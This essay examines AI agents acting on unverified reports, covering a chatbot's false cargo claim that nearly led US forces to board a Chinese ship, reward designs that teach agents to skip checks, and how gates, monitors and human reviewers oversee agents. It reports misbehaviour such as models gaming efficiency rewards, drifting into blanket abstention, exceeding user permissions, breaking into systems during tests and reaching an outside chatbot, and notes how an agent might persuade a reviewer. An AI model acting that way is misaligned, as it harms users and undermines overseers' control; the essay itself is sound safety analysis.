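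The date of a report can help with both errors. If a report describes an event from after the model's training ended, the event's absence from the training data is not evidence that the report is false. If the report is old, as the United Airlines article was in 2008, information from training may be enough to show that it is not current news.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen revealed the incident that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials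 called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the error was discovered shortly before the planned operation.

Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), a blog post that retells CNN's article, gives more detail about how the claim traveled. The post is a weaker source than CNN, and its headline says the United States almost "struck" the ship, when the plan was to board it. The table follows the post's account and adds a question that somebody could have asked at each handover.

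| Handover | What happened | A question that could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| From the chatbot to the analyst | The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the cargo was nuclear | Which line of the ship's manifest supports this? |
| From the analyst to a finished report | The analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format for intelligence | Has a person confirmed the central claim? |
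| From the analyst's command to the wider military | The report circulated | Who identified the cargo, and how? |
| From the report's readers to the forces | Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off | Does any source that didn't rely on this report say the same? |

People may have tried to check the claim at some of these points. We know only that no check stopped it until the end.

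The second handover may have done the most to hide the problem. Officers expect a report in the standard format to have gone through the usual review, so they may have assumed from the format that somebody had checked the cargo. The word "vetted" had a similar effect on the Associated Press's editors in 2022. An AI model makes this mistake easier to make, because it can give an unsupported guess the same layout and confident tone as a well-supported finding.

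Someone eventually examined the report itself and found that the identification was wrong. It isn't clear from the public accounts who did this, what made them suspicious or what evidence settled the matter. Preparing a boarding takes time, which gave them a chance to find the error. An AI agent able to act on the report directly might have done so within seconds.

CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and according to Brittiney V, the ship's name, its owner and the chatbot's identity are also undisclosed. The story relies on anonymous sources, and The Straits Times reported that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The decision to cancel the operation is consistent with the first claim,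 but the second is one person's judgment of what China would have done.

The Straits Times doesn't name haste as a cause in its account. A chatbot can misread a cargo list whether or not the analyst is in a hurry, and an analyst with plenty of time may still trust the answer. It is also unclear how much time the military had. If the ship was days from port, officers could have spent a few more hours checking at almost no risk. If it was about to unload, waiting could have meant losing track of the cargo, and they would have had to weigh the risk of acting too late against the risk of boarding a Chinese ship by mistake.

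## Training agents to choose when to check

An agent can learn to skip checks during training, before it competes with another agent. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score falls with every second the agent takes or every search it runs, training pushes the model to act quickly and check less, as competition would.

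### How a reward can teach an agent to skip the check

A reward for an agent that acts on reports could take the form

R = S − cT − H

where S is the reward for success and H is the penalty for a harmful error. T can be time, tool calls or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model generates), and c is the price of each one. In the earlier example, S is 10, H is the loss L, and a one-minute check costs 2 if the agent then acts on a true report. The table shows the average reward for two policies under different training conditions.

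| False reports in training | Penalty for acting on one | Acting at once | Checking once first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 4.00 | 5.68 |
| 1% | 20 | 9.70 | 7.50 |
| 20% | None | 8.00 | 6.08 |
| 0.2% | 600 | 8.78 | 7.46 |

Checking scores higher than acting at once only in the first row. With a penalty of 20, it scores higher only if more than about 12% of the training reports are false. In the third row, many of the training reports are false, but acting on them doesn't lower the model's score. In the last row, the penalty is severe, but only one report in 500 is false. An agent that learned from that data to act at once would lose an average of 112 per report in a job where one report in five was false.

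These figures assume that true and false reports look alike until the agent checks them. But the third row is close to common practice. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train most leading search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as admitting ignorance.

### Penalties for long reasoning

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of making a model reason more briefly. They trained a small DeepSeek model on competition mathematics and tested it on four sets of problems.

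| Rule during training | Average accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Answers over 8,192 tokens count as wrong | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| Answers over 4,096 tokens count as wrong | 49.4% | 1,646 |
| Shorter correct answers earn more than longer ones | 54.7% | 3,085 |
| Correct answers earn a bonus if they meet a length target that depends on difficulty | 60.3% | 3,520 |

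The strict cutoff reduced accuracy most on the hardest problems, from 28.9% to 19.2%. The bonus in the last row cut token use by almost two-thirds and raised accuracy, although some of the gain may have come from the extra training in mathematics.

Liu and colleagues also had another model label each reasoning step to see what had disappeared. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labeled steps to just above 10%, while the share of verification steps stayed about the same. But the answers had become about two-thirds shorter, so each one probably contained far fewer verification steps.

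Losing some of these checks may do no harm. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats much of this rechecking as overused and describes a way to interrupt it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty that falls mainly on the steps that contribute least to the right answer. The penalty made reasoning 56.3% shorter and raised accuracy by 4.3%. But these results are little guide to the harm from skipping a call to a hospital or a look at a court record, because those checks give an agent new evidence and rereading its own algebra does not.

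### Penalties for tool calls

An agent usually checks a report by calling a tool, such as a search engine, which takes time and money. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), a search cost half a cent, orders of magnitude more than the text the models generated.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, designed a reward called OTC-PO that favors correct answers with few calls. In one version, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns

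sin(πm / (m + n))

where m is the number of calls in this attempt and n is the smallest number in any correct attempt at the same question so far. If n is 1, a correct answer earns 1 after one call, 0.87 after two and 0.71 after three. A different formula applies if n is zero, and it gives 0.87 to a correct answer after one search. A single lucky guess can therefore set the standard, and from then on an attempt that checks first earns less than the guess did.

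In another version of the method, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its searches on one set of questions from 3.3 to 1.0 per question, and its accuracy hardly changed, going from 44.9% to 44.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model made 42% fewer searches, but its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. The researchers had also tried adding the reward for few calls to the reward for a correct answer, instead of multiplying them. The model then raised its score by making fewer calls without finding the answer.

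Discouraging tool calls during training can also improve accuracy. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a reward for efficiency reduced a model's calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per scientific claim, and the model judged more of the claims correctly. In *Search-G1* (2026), removing the penalty for searching led to more searches and lower accuracy. However, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

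*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs, and the reward compares the number of calls in each attempt with that fixed budget. The reward also penalizes missing evidence. An attempt that makes no calls receives a penalty equal to the full budget, even if its answer is correct.

On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, a 9-billion-parameter model went from 8.3 calls per task to 3.4, while its success rate slipped from 40.2% to 39.8%. A 27-billion-parameter model halved its calls, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. When Ye and colleagues trained the larger model with OTC-PO, it eventually made only about one call per hundred attempts.

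### Whether the lost calls were checks

Most of these experiments measure the number of calls but not their purpose. Ye and colleagues had an AI judge classify the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model stopped making after training. Of these, 58% were repeats and 20% brought no new information, but 21% were necessary. The model made almost five fewer calls per task, about one of which was necessary. Its success rate probably held up because it also got stuck less often. Before training, 15.6% of its attempts used up all 20 permitted calls, nearly always without success. After training, only 1.4% used them all.

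The judge's definition of waste includes verifying a confirmed result again, which would be dangerous for an agent that reads news. At L = 600, acting is worthwhile only after the second independent check.

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to repair software and rewarded it only if the finished repair passed a set of tests. They also counted the tests the agent ran itself. That number fell later in training, although the agent had a testing tool and received reminders to use it, possibly because running tests earned it nothing unless they changed the final repair. A second model, whose job was to improve the agent's tools, responded by changing the tool that prepares a repair so that it runs the relevant tests automatically.

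### Learning when to stop

Some researchers train models to abstain, which for an agent would mean not acting on a report. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error, so the size of the penalty sets how confident the agent must be before acting. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a model that got a hard logic puzzle right in 40.6% of attempts and wrong in 48.4%. After training with a penalty of 1, it was wrong in 7.8% and abstained in 70.3%, leaving at most 22% correct. With a penalty of 5, it always abstained.

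Abstaining may be the right policy for a puzzle the model can't solve reliably, but training can make a model abstain too often. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) shows how a model can drift toward never answering. Once it nearly always abstains, the training signal that could correct it almost vanishes. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that a model became far too cautious unless it also lost points for abstaining on questions that had an answer.

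Training an agent to meet deadlines requires a different reward. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured elapsed time, including the wait for tools, and varied both the tools' delays and the deadline. Their reward gives nothing for a late answer, and gives a correct answer on time a bonus that grows with the share of the available time the model has used. With three-quarters of the usual time, their 8-billion-parameter model finished 52% of a set of difficult science questions before the deadline and got 36% right, compared with 36% and 20% for an ordinary model of the same size. The bonus suits a fixed deadline, such as the close of a market, but it would teach an agent to wait too long when an opportunity loses value every minute.

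### Calibrate-Then-Act

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) give the model an estimate of its own uncertainty and let it work out whether another look is worthwhile. They begin with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The player can choose a box at once or look inside boxes first, but each look multiplies the prize by a known factor γ, between 0 and 1. The best rule is to choose a box as soon as the probability that it holds the prize is greater than γ. If the most likely box has a 60% chance, the player should choose it when γ is 0.5 and look first when γ is 0.8.

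Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 23% of games when it did not know the probabilities and in 94% when the prompt contained them. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the probabilities raised the figure only from 11% to 20%. Deciding whether to check therefore also takes time, because the model needs to reason step by step to use the probabilities well.

Ding and colleagues then applied the method to factual questions, which the model could answer from memory or after retrieving documents once. It works in four steps:

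1. The model states how confident it is that it can answer from memory.
2. A statistical correction, fitted to other questions with known answers, turns that figure into a realistic probability.
3. The prompt gives the model this probability, the chance of success after retrieval, and γ.
4. The model reasons about the choice, then answers or retrieves.

The model should retrieve when γ times its chance of answering correctly after retrieval is at least as high as its chance of answering correctly from memory. For example, if retrieval leads to a correct answer 58% of the time and γ is 0.5, retrieving is worth 0.29, so the model should answer without retrieving if it is more than 29% sure.

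| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without the probabilities | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Calibrate-Then-Act improved slightly on the model's unaided decisions, but it responded much more to the penalty for retrieving, doing so often when the penalty was low and seldom when it was high.

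In a third task, the model had to write a program to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. It could run the program straight away or first run tests that revealed parts of the format but carried a reward penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the model always tested first, whatever the penalty. When the prompt also gave probabilities for each format, training raised the average reward to 0.268, and the model adjusted its behavior to the penalty.

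A wrong answer in these tasks earns zero reward and does no further harm, so the rule can require a model to answer when it is only 30% sure. Using the method for trading or network defense would require a reward that penalizes errors and an option to do nothing.

### Where training can go wrong

The method depends on the correction in its second step. Before the correction, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 62 percentage points. Most of that error must have been overconfidence, since the model could answer only about 23% of the questions correctly. At a stated confidence of 80%, it would never have retrieved anything, because γ was at most 0.65. The correction reduced the average error to 3 points on questions of the same kind, but Moon's results with trivia questions suggest that it may not carry over to other kinds. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) also found that models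 often misjudge whether they need a tool. For most of the open models tested, simple estimators based on the model's internal state were better at predicting this.

A grader that sees only the result can't distinguish a careful decision from a lucky one. When the report in the example is true, acting at once scores 10 and checking first scores at most 8, so the agent learns from every true report to skip the check, and learns to check only from false ones.

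A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, can make this worse. It compares several attempts at the same task and usually divides the differences in score by the spread within the group, so a loss of 600 on a false report counts about as much as a gain of 2 on a true one. If 80% of reports are true, training pushes the model toward skipping the check about four times as often as toward making it, however large the loss. Subtracting the average score of the other attempts without dividing by the spread would avoid this.

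A penalty for checking that works in one job may also be wrong for another. The 9-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained kept its success rate on GAIA but fell from 75.8% to 63.2% on a set of simpler questions. Most of those questions needed only two steps, so there were fewer unnecessary steps to remove. The penalty for errors has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty builds in one threshold, so if errors become more or less serious, developers generally have to retrain the model or choose another.

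A developer could instead state the penalties for checking and for acting on wrong information in each prompt, and vary them during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a useful control, in which one group of models sees varied thresholds in its prompts while the actual penalty stays fixed. If those models behaved like the ones trained with varied penalties, then varying the penalty would have added nothing.

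### A proposed training set

The proposed training set would consist of simulated reports, each with a search tool, a deadline and a stated loss for acting if the report is false. Many reports would come in pairs, one true and one false, with the same style and level of detail, so that the agent could tell them apart only by checking. The share of false reports would vary between groups of tasks, and the agent would have a rough estimate of that share.

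Some reports would have several supporting pages that all came from one source, including copies that a language model had reworded, while others would have independent confirmation. The agent would state its probability before acting and lose points for becoming more confident after reading a copy.

The deadline, how quickly the gain fades and how long each tool takes would also vary. In some tasks, no useful check could finish in time.

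In a simulation, the designers would know how often each check passes true and false reports, so they could score a decision by its average result instead of by what happened to be true. A lucky guess would then no longer score higher than a careful check. This scoring would work only in simulation, because real news doesn't come with known error rates.

The greatest risk is that the agent learns to recognize planted reports by their style and stops checking anything that looks different. Developers should therefore test it on real hoaxes and surprising but true reports that were not in the training set, using unfamiliar tools and deadlines.

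## Where to place checks between information and action

Even a well-trained agent may skip a necessary check. Its owner can build checks into the surrounding software so that they run whether or not the model initiates them. Whether a check prevents a mistake or only detects it often depends on where the check runs.

### Following a report through the system

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent reads that a fire has destroyed a supplier's factory and considers ordering the same parts elsewhere for $200,000. The report may be false, and somebody could discover that at four points.

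Before the agent reads an incoming report, software can record its source and date and look for earlier copies. One check then covers every later decision that uses the report. But nobody knows yet whether the agent will use the report to write a note or to place a large order, so checking every report thoroughly at this stage would waste a lot of time.

When the agent decides whether to act, it compares how likely it thinks the report is to be true with its threshold for acting. At this point it has the most information about why it wants to act, but it may also be under pressure to finish the task.

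Software at the gate holds the finished order until a check passes. The exact amount and cancellation terms are known by then, so the check can require more evidence for a $200,000 order than for a $200 one.

Afterwards, a monitor (a person or program that reviews the agent's actions) can look for corrections and cancel the order if the new supplier still allows it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes checks on both the information that Claude Code, a programming agent, receives and the actions it proposes. A program scans incoming web pages, files and other material for hidden instructions that could hijack the agent, and adds a warning if it finds any. A separate model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the material the agent has read. It doesn't see the agent's explanations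 either, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

Such a gate checks whether the user authorized an action, not whether the reason for the action is true. If the purchasing agent had permission to replace a lost supplier, the gate would approve the order even without a fire. To catch false reports, a gate also needs to receive the claim behind the action, and it should look for evidence itself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

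When several agents work together, some of their work can go unchecked. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither would cover a false report that another agent picked up partway through. The guide therefore advises putting the check next to the tool that changes something, which here is the tool that places orders.

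### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check must finish before the agent can act, while a parallel check runs as the agent works and may finish after it has acted. Input checks in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's software kit for building agents, run in parallel by default, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. This keeps latency low, but the agent may have used its tools before a check fails. In blocking mode, the model doesn't start until the check has passed. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

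A parallel check can prevent a mistake only if it finishes before the agent acts. If the purchasing agent takes five seconds to prepare its order and the check takes three, the check finishes in time and adds no delay. If the agent takes only two seconds, the order goes out one second before the check finishes. Response times vary, so the same check may finish in time for some orders and too late for others.

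A developer can avoid this problem by starting the check when the report arrives and making the gate wait for the result. The order then goes out after five seconds in the first case and three in the second, compared with eight and five seconds if the agent started only after the check had finished.

A parallel check that finishes late can't prevent immediate harm, such as when traders have already read an alert or a fraudster has already withdrawn money, but it can still limit an action that happens in steps. If the agent splits its purchase into 20 orders and the information fails the check after the second, the software can stop the other 18.

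A check can run in parallel with the action if the check and any repair can both be finished before the harm becomes permanent. If the new supplier allows free cancellation for 30 minutes, a ten-minute check leaves 20 minutes to cancel. If the supplier starts cutting metal immediately, the agent has to finish the check before ordering.

Developers also use "parallel" to mean running several checks at the same time. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* explains how to do this. The wait is then as long as the slowest check rather than their combined time, and the checks can still block the action.

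Developers also have to decide what happens if a check fails to run, perhaps because the model behind it is overloaded. In 2025, a separate guardrails library from OpenAI let the agent continue by default, as if the check had passed. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead advises refusing the action if the review times out. The right default depends on the loss from a false alarm. In the earlier example, acting without a check is worth 4 when L is 20 but −112 when L is 600, so only the first agent could reasonably continue. Breaking news may make time-outs more common, because many agents will request checks at once.

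### Staged checks

A quick screen can decide which actions need a slower review. Suppose the screen takes 0.2 seconds and flags 5% of actions, and each review takes 10 seconds. The average delay is 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7 seconds, compared with 10 seconds if every action were reviewed.

Reviewing only the actions that a screen flags lets more bad actions through than reviewing everything. If the screen flags 80% of bad actions and the review catches 95% of those, the staged system stops 76%, whereas reviewing everything would stop 95%. If 10 of every 1,000 actions are bad, the staged system lets through an average of 2.4 of them instead of 0.5, but saves a little over two and a half hours of waiting. It is the better choice if each extra bad action does less harm than about 82 minutes of delay.

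Even a perfect reviewer would raise the share of bad actions stopped only from 76% to 80%, because the other 20% never reach the reviewer. A screen that flagged 95% of bad actions would raise the share to about 90%, but would probably flag more harmless actions too. If it flagged 20% of all actions, the average delay would rise to 2.2 seconds.

The delay is also uneven around the average, with most actions waiting 0.2 seconds and flagged ones waiting 10.2. A screen that flags surprising news will slow the agent most on the reports where speed may matter most.

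Claude Code's gate checks actions in two stages. A model first gives a one-word verdict, erring toward blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the gate on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
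|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also released some actions that the first had rightly stopped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

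A staged search can also miss cases if somebody leaves material out before the first stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to help search about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the screen flagged. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

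### Asking several models

An owner can also ask several models whether a report is true. *Balancing Information Accuracy and Response Timeliness in Networked LLMs* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2025) shows that if the models are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best way to combine their answers is a majority vote adjusted for how likely the claim was to be true before they answered. If three such models are each right 80% of the time and the claim is as likely to be true as false, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

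That rule treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. For an agent that acts on reports, the number of votes it needs should depend on L. Each "true" vote from an 80% accurate model multiplies the odds by 4, and each "false" vote divides them by 4. If a report starts at odds of 4 to 1, two votes out of three raise the odds to 16. That is enough when L is 20 and the agent needs odds above 2, but not when L is 600 and it needs more than 60. Three votes out of three raise the odds to 256, which is enough in both cases. (These figures ignore the gain lost while the models are answering.)

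Three models that read the same false web page may all make the same mistake. Suppose that half the time all three give the same answer for the same reason, and otherwise they err independently. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the chance that all three call a false report true rises from 0.8% to 10.4%. A unanimous vote then raises the odds to only about 25, so at L = 600 the agent should not act even if all three agree.

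Models from different companies may misread a page in different ways, but if the page itself is false, they can all read it correctly and still be wrong. It is more useful to give each model different evidence, such as a recording of the event for one and an official record for another, and to test whether those sources are independent.

Waiting for every answer also takes longer. In Turkmen and colleagues' model, every language model takes the same time to produce an answer, but the time a question takes to reach it varies at random. If that delay averages one second, the longest of three delays averages 1.83 seconds and the longest of ten averages 2.93. An agent that needs only two votes can stop waiting as soon as it has them.

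### Human approval as a queue

Requests for a person's approval form a queue. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order, taking a random amount of time on each. If requests arrive at an average rate of a per hour and the reviewer can handle m per hour, the average time from request to decision is 1/(m − a) hours. The figures below are for a reviewer who can handle 12 requests an hour, or one every five minutes.

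| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 | 120 minutes |
| 12 or more | The queue keeps growing |

When a reviewer is already busy, one extra request an hour doubles the delay. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the 60-minute delay to a little over six minutes. With one reviewer, a screen that cut requests from 11 to 6 an hour would reduce the delay to 10 minutes.

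Breaking news makes queues worse because the requests arrive together. If one event produces 30 requests at once and the reviewer needs five minutes for each, the last waits two and a half hours. In the earlier examples, the gain from acting starts at 10 and falls by 2 a minute, so it is gone by the time the reviewer finishes even the first request. Having a person approve each action is no use for such fast decisions, although a person can still set the agent's limits in advance.

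*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) points out that programming agents already produce more than people can check carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI moved most approvals to a second AI agent. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. The second agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside the sandbox.

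In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person reviewing 12 requests an hour would have needed 60 hours for all 720.

These figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security and never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

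### How carefully people review

People who approve a long series of harmless requests may stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

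Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a programming task. At some point, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behavior the researchers were measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

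Adding the testers' judgment to the automatic check would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six commands that the check missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own systems might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

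A false report is probably harder to catch than a dangerous command, because nothing in the proposed action looks wrong. If an agent orders $200,000 of parts in response to a reported factory fire, the order looks the same whether or not the fire happened. An approval request should therefore include the claim, its earliest source, the checks already made and the deadline for a decision.

### How long a monitor takes to stop an agent

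A monitor that checks actions after they happen doesn't delay them, but harm can continue until somebody stops the agent. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that.

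Detection took at most 15 minutes of a delay of up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. An instant detector would have saved little time, whereas letting the reviewer pause the run immediately could have saved most of it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to let the run continue, but a trading agent that makes a decision every four minutes would make about 42 decisions during a delay of that length. Pausing an agent is usually easy to reverse, so a monitor can have a low threshold for pausing it and a higher one for shutting it down.

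Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers don't want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced a new level of access for independent evaluators, and did not have that access.

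Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. The review concerns misbehaving models, not agents misled by false news. For either problem, an owner who relies on monitoring has to know how much of the agents' activity is monitored and how long it takes to stop them.

### Acting early without doing everything at once

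An agent can do a small part of an action at once and the rest after a check, but this doesn't always help. If gains and losses both grow in proportion to the size of the action, then in the example with L at 20, doing half at once and half after the check is worth 4.84, less than the 5.68 from doing all of it after the check.

But harm often grows faster than the size of the mistake. A large sale, for example, can push down the price the seller receives. If the loss grows with the square of the size, the best policy in this example is to do a little over a quarter at once and the rest after the check. That policy is worth 5.94. A small first step also limits the damage when the owner's estimate of the probability is wrong.

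An agent can sometimes take a less disruptive action while it waits for confirmation. After an alarming reading from a river gauge, it could alert emergency crews and open shelters at once, but wait for a second reading before telling the whole town to leave. Needless alerts to crews would be less likely than needless evacuation orders to make residents ignore a real warning. An agent that suspects an intrusion on a laptop can also isolate it for ten minutes, then reconnect it automatically unless somebody confirms the intrusion.

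A hold delays only the step that can't be reversed. Software can keep an email in the outbox for a minute, or move a deleted file to a folder from which the user can recover it for a month. OpenAI's kit stores the state of a paused agent, so the agent can continue from the same point even if a person approves the action much later. The hold needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers, and cancelling the action is safer when a mistake would do great harm.

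Preparation can also run alongside a check. The purchasing agent can ask for quotes and fill in its order while the gate checks for evidence of the fire. If preparing takes 40 seconds and the check takes 60, the order can go out after 60 seconds instead of 100. Software outside the agent should control the release, because an agent under pressure might send a finished order before the check is done. That software should also recheck the price, which may have changed since the agent filled in the order.

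An agent can act before a check if the action can be undone, provided the owner has tested the undo process and the agent has saved what that process needs. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a prior check because programmers can review and reverse the edits with version control. But restoring a file doesn't reverse what the faulty version did while it was running. The owner should therefore work out how long an action can be undone and make sure the check finishes within that time.

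### When the news changes after the decision

Any delay before an action creates another risk, because a report may be true when the agent decides and out of date when it acts. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) give an example in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*. At 13:05 an assistant chooses a restaurant for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces repairs at a substation, starting at 19:50. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant, but the substation supplies its district, so the restaurant will have no power.

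The paper defines six times for every decision:

1. when somebody wrote the evidence
2. when the agent last verified it
3. when the agent decided
4. the last moment at which it can change the decision
5. when it acts
6. when the result becomes known

Even a perfect check at the moment of decision can't catch later changes. If a fact changes at a constant rate r, the chance that it still holds after a time t is at most e^(−rt). For a fact that changes once a day on average, that limit is 73% over the 7 hours and 25 minutes between choosing the restaurant and eating there. If a decision depends on several facts, their rates add up, so the chance that all of them still hold is lower.

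Merimi and colleagues propose a ledger of decisions the agent has made but not yet carried out. Each entry records the choice, the alternatives, the deadlines, the evidence and background facts such as which substation supplies the district. When it decides, the model also writes three to eight "watch conditions", events that would spoil the plan. A search program compares each new notice with the open entries and sends it to the three that match best. Just before the deadline for changing a decision, the model reads the notices sent to that entry and keeps or changes its choice. If an entry has received no notices, the model does no further work on it.

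The share of correct final decisions is

A = (1 − c)K + c[dS + (1 − d)M]

Here c is the share of decisions that should change, K is the share of the other decisions that the model keeps, and d is the share of decisive news that arrives. S is the chance that the model changes a decision that should change when it has that news, and M is the chance that it does so without the news. If no later news arrives, the model keeps every decision, so K is 1, d and M are 0, and A is 1 − c.

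The tests used invented places and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. In the hardest test, half of the 128 decisions should have changed. About 79 notices appeared while each decision was open, and for each decision that should have changed, only one notice was decisive. The table also counts misleading deliveries, out of a possible 96. These were notices about something that an entry's background facts mentioned but the plan didn't depend on.

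| How the system chose which news to deliver | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading deliveries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later news | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Notices that name the chosen option | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Match with the text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Match with all background facts as well | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
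| Match with watch conditions as well | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Everything | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Watch conditions delivered nearly all the decisive news with few distractions, which helped the weaker models most. Claude did about as well when it received everything, so for a strong model the main benefit was less reading. Delivering everything took about three times as many tokens as using watch conditions, and a real news feed would contain far more than 79 items.

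The models changed the decision in at least 90.6% of cases once decisive news arrived. Most of their mistakes were about timing. When the researchers supplied only related news, Qwen and Ministral abandoned every plan for which the disruption would end before the plan began, while Claude kept them all. In another test, a rule that discarded notices about events starting after the plan had ended raised Qwen's score from 85.3% to 92.0%, although the test had only 75 decisions, so the gain could be due to chance.

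The test decisions had only two options and a single deadline, and the records contained all the facts that linked each notice to a decision. Real agents will often fail to record something that later matters. The ledger also treats every notice as true. A false notice about the substation would send the diners elsewhere for no reason, so changing a decision needs its own check. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and asking the user to confirm important changes.

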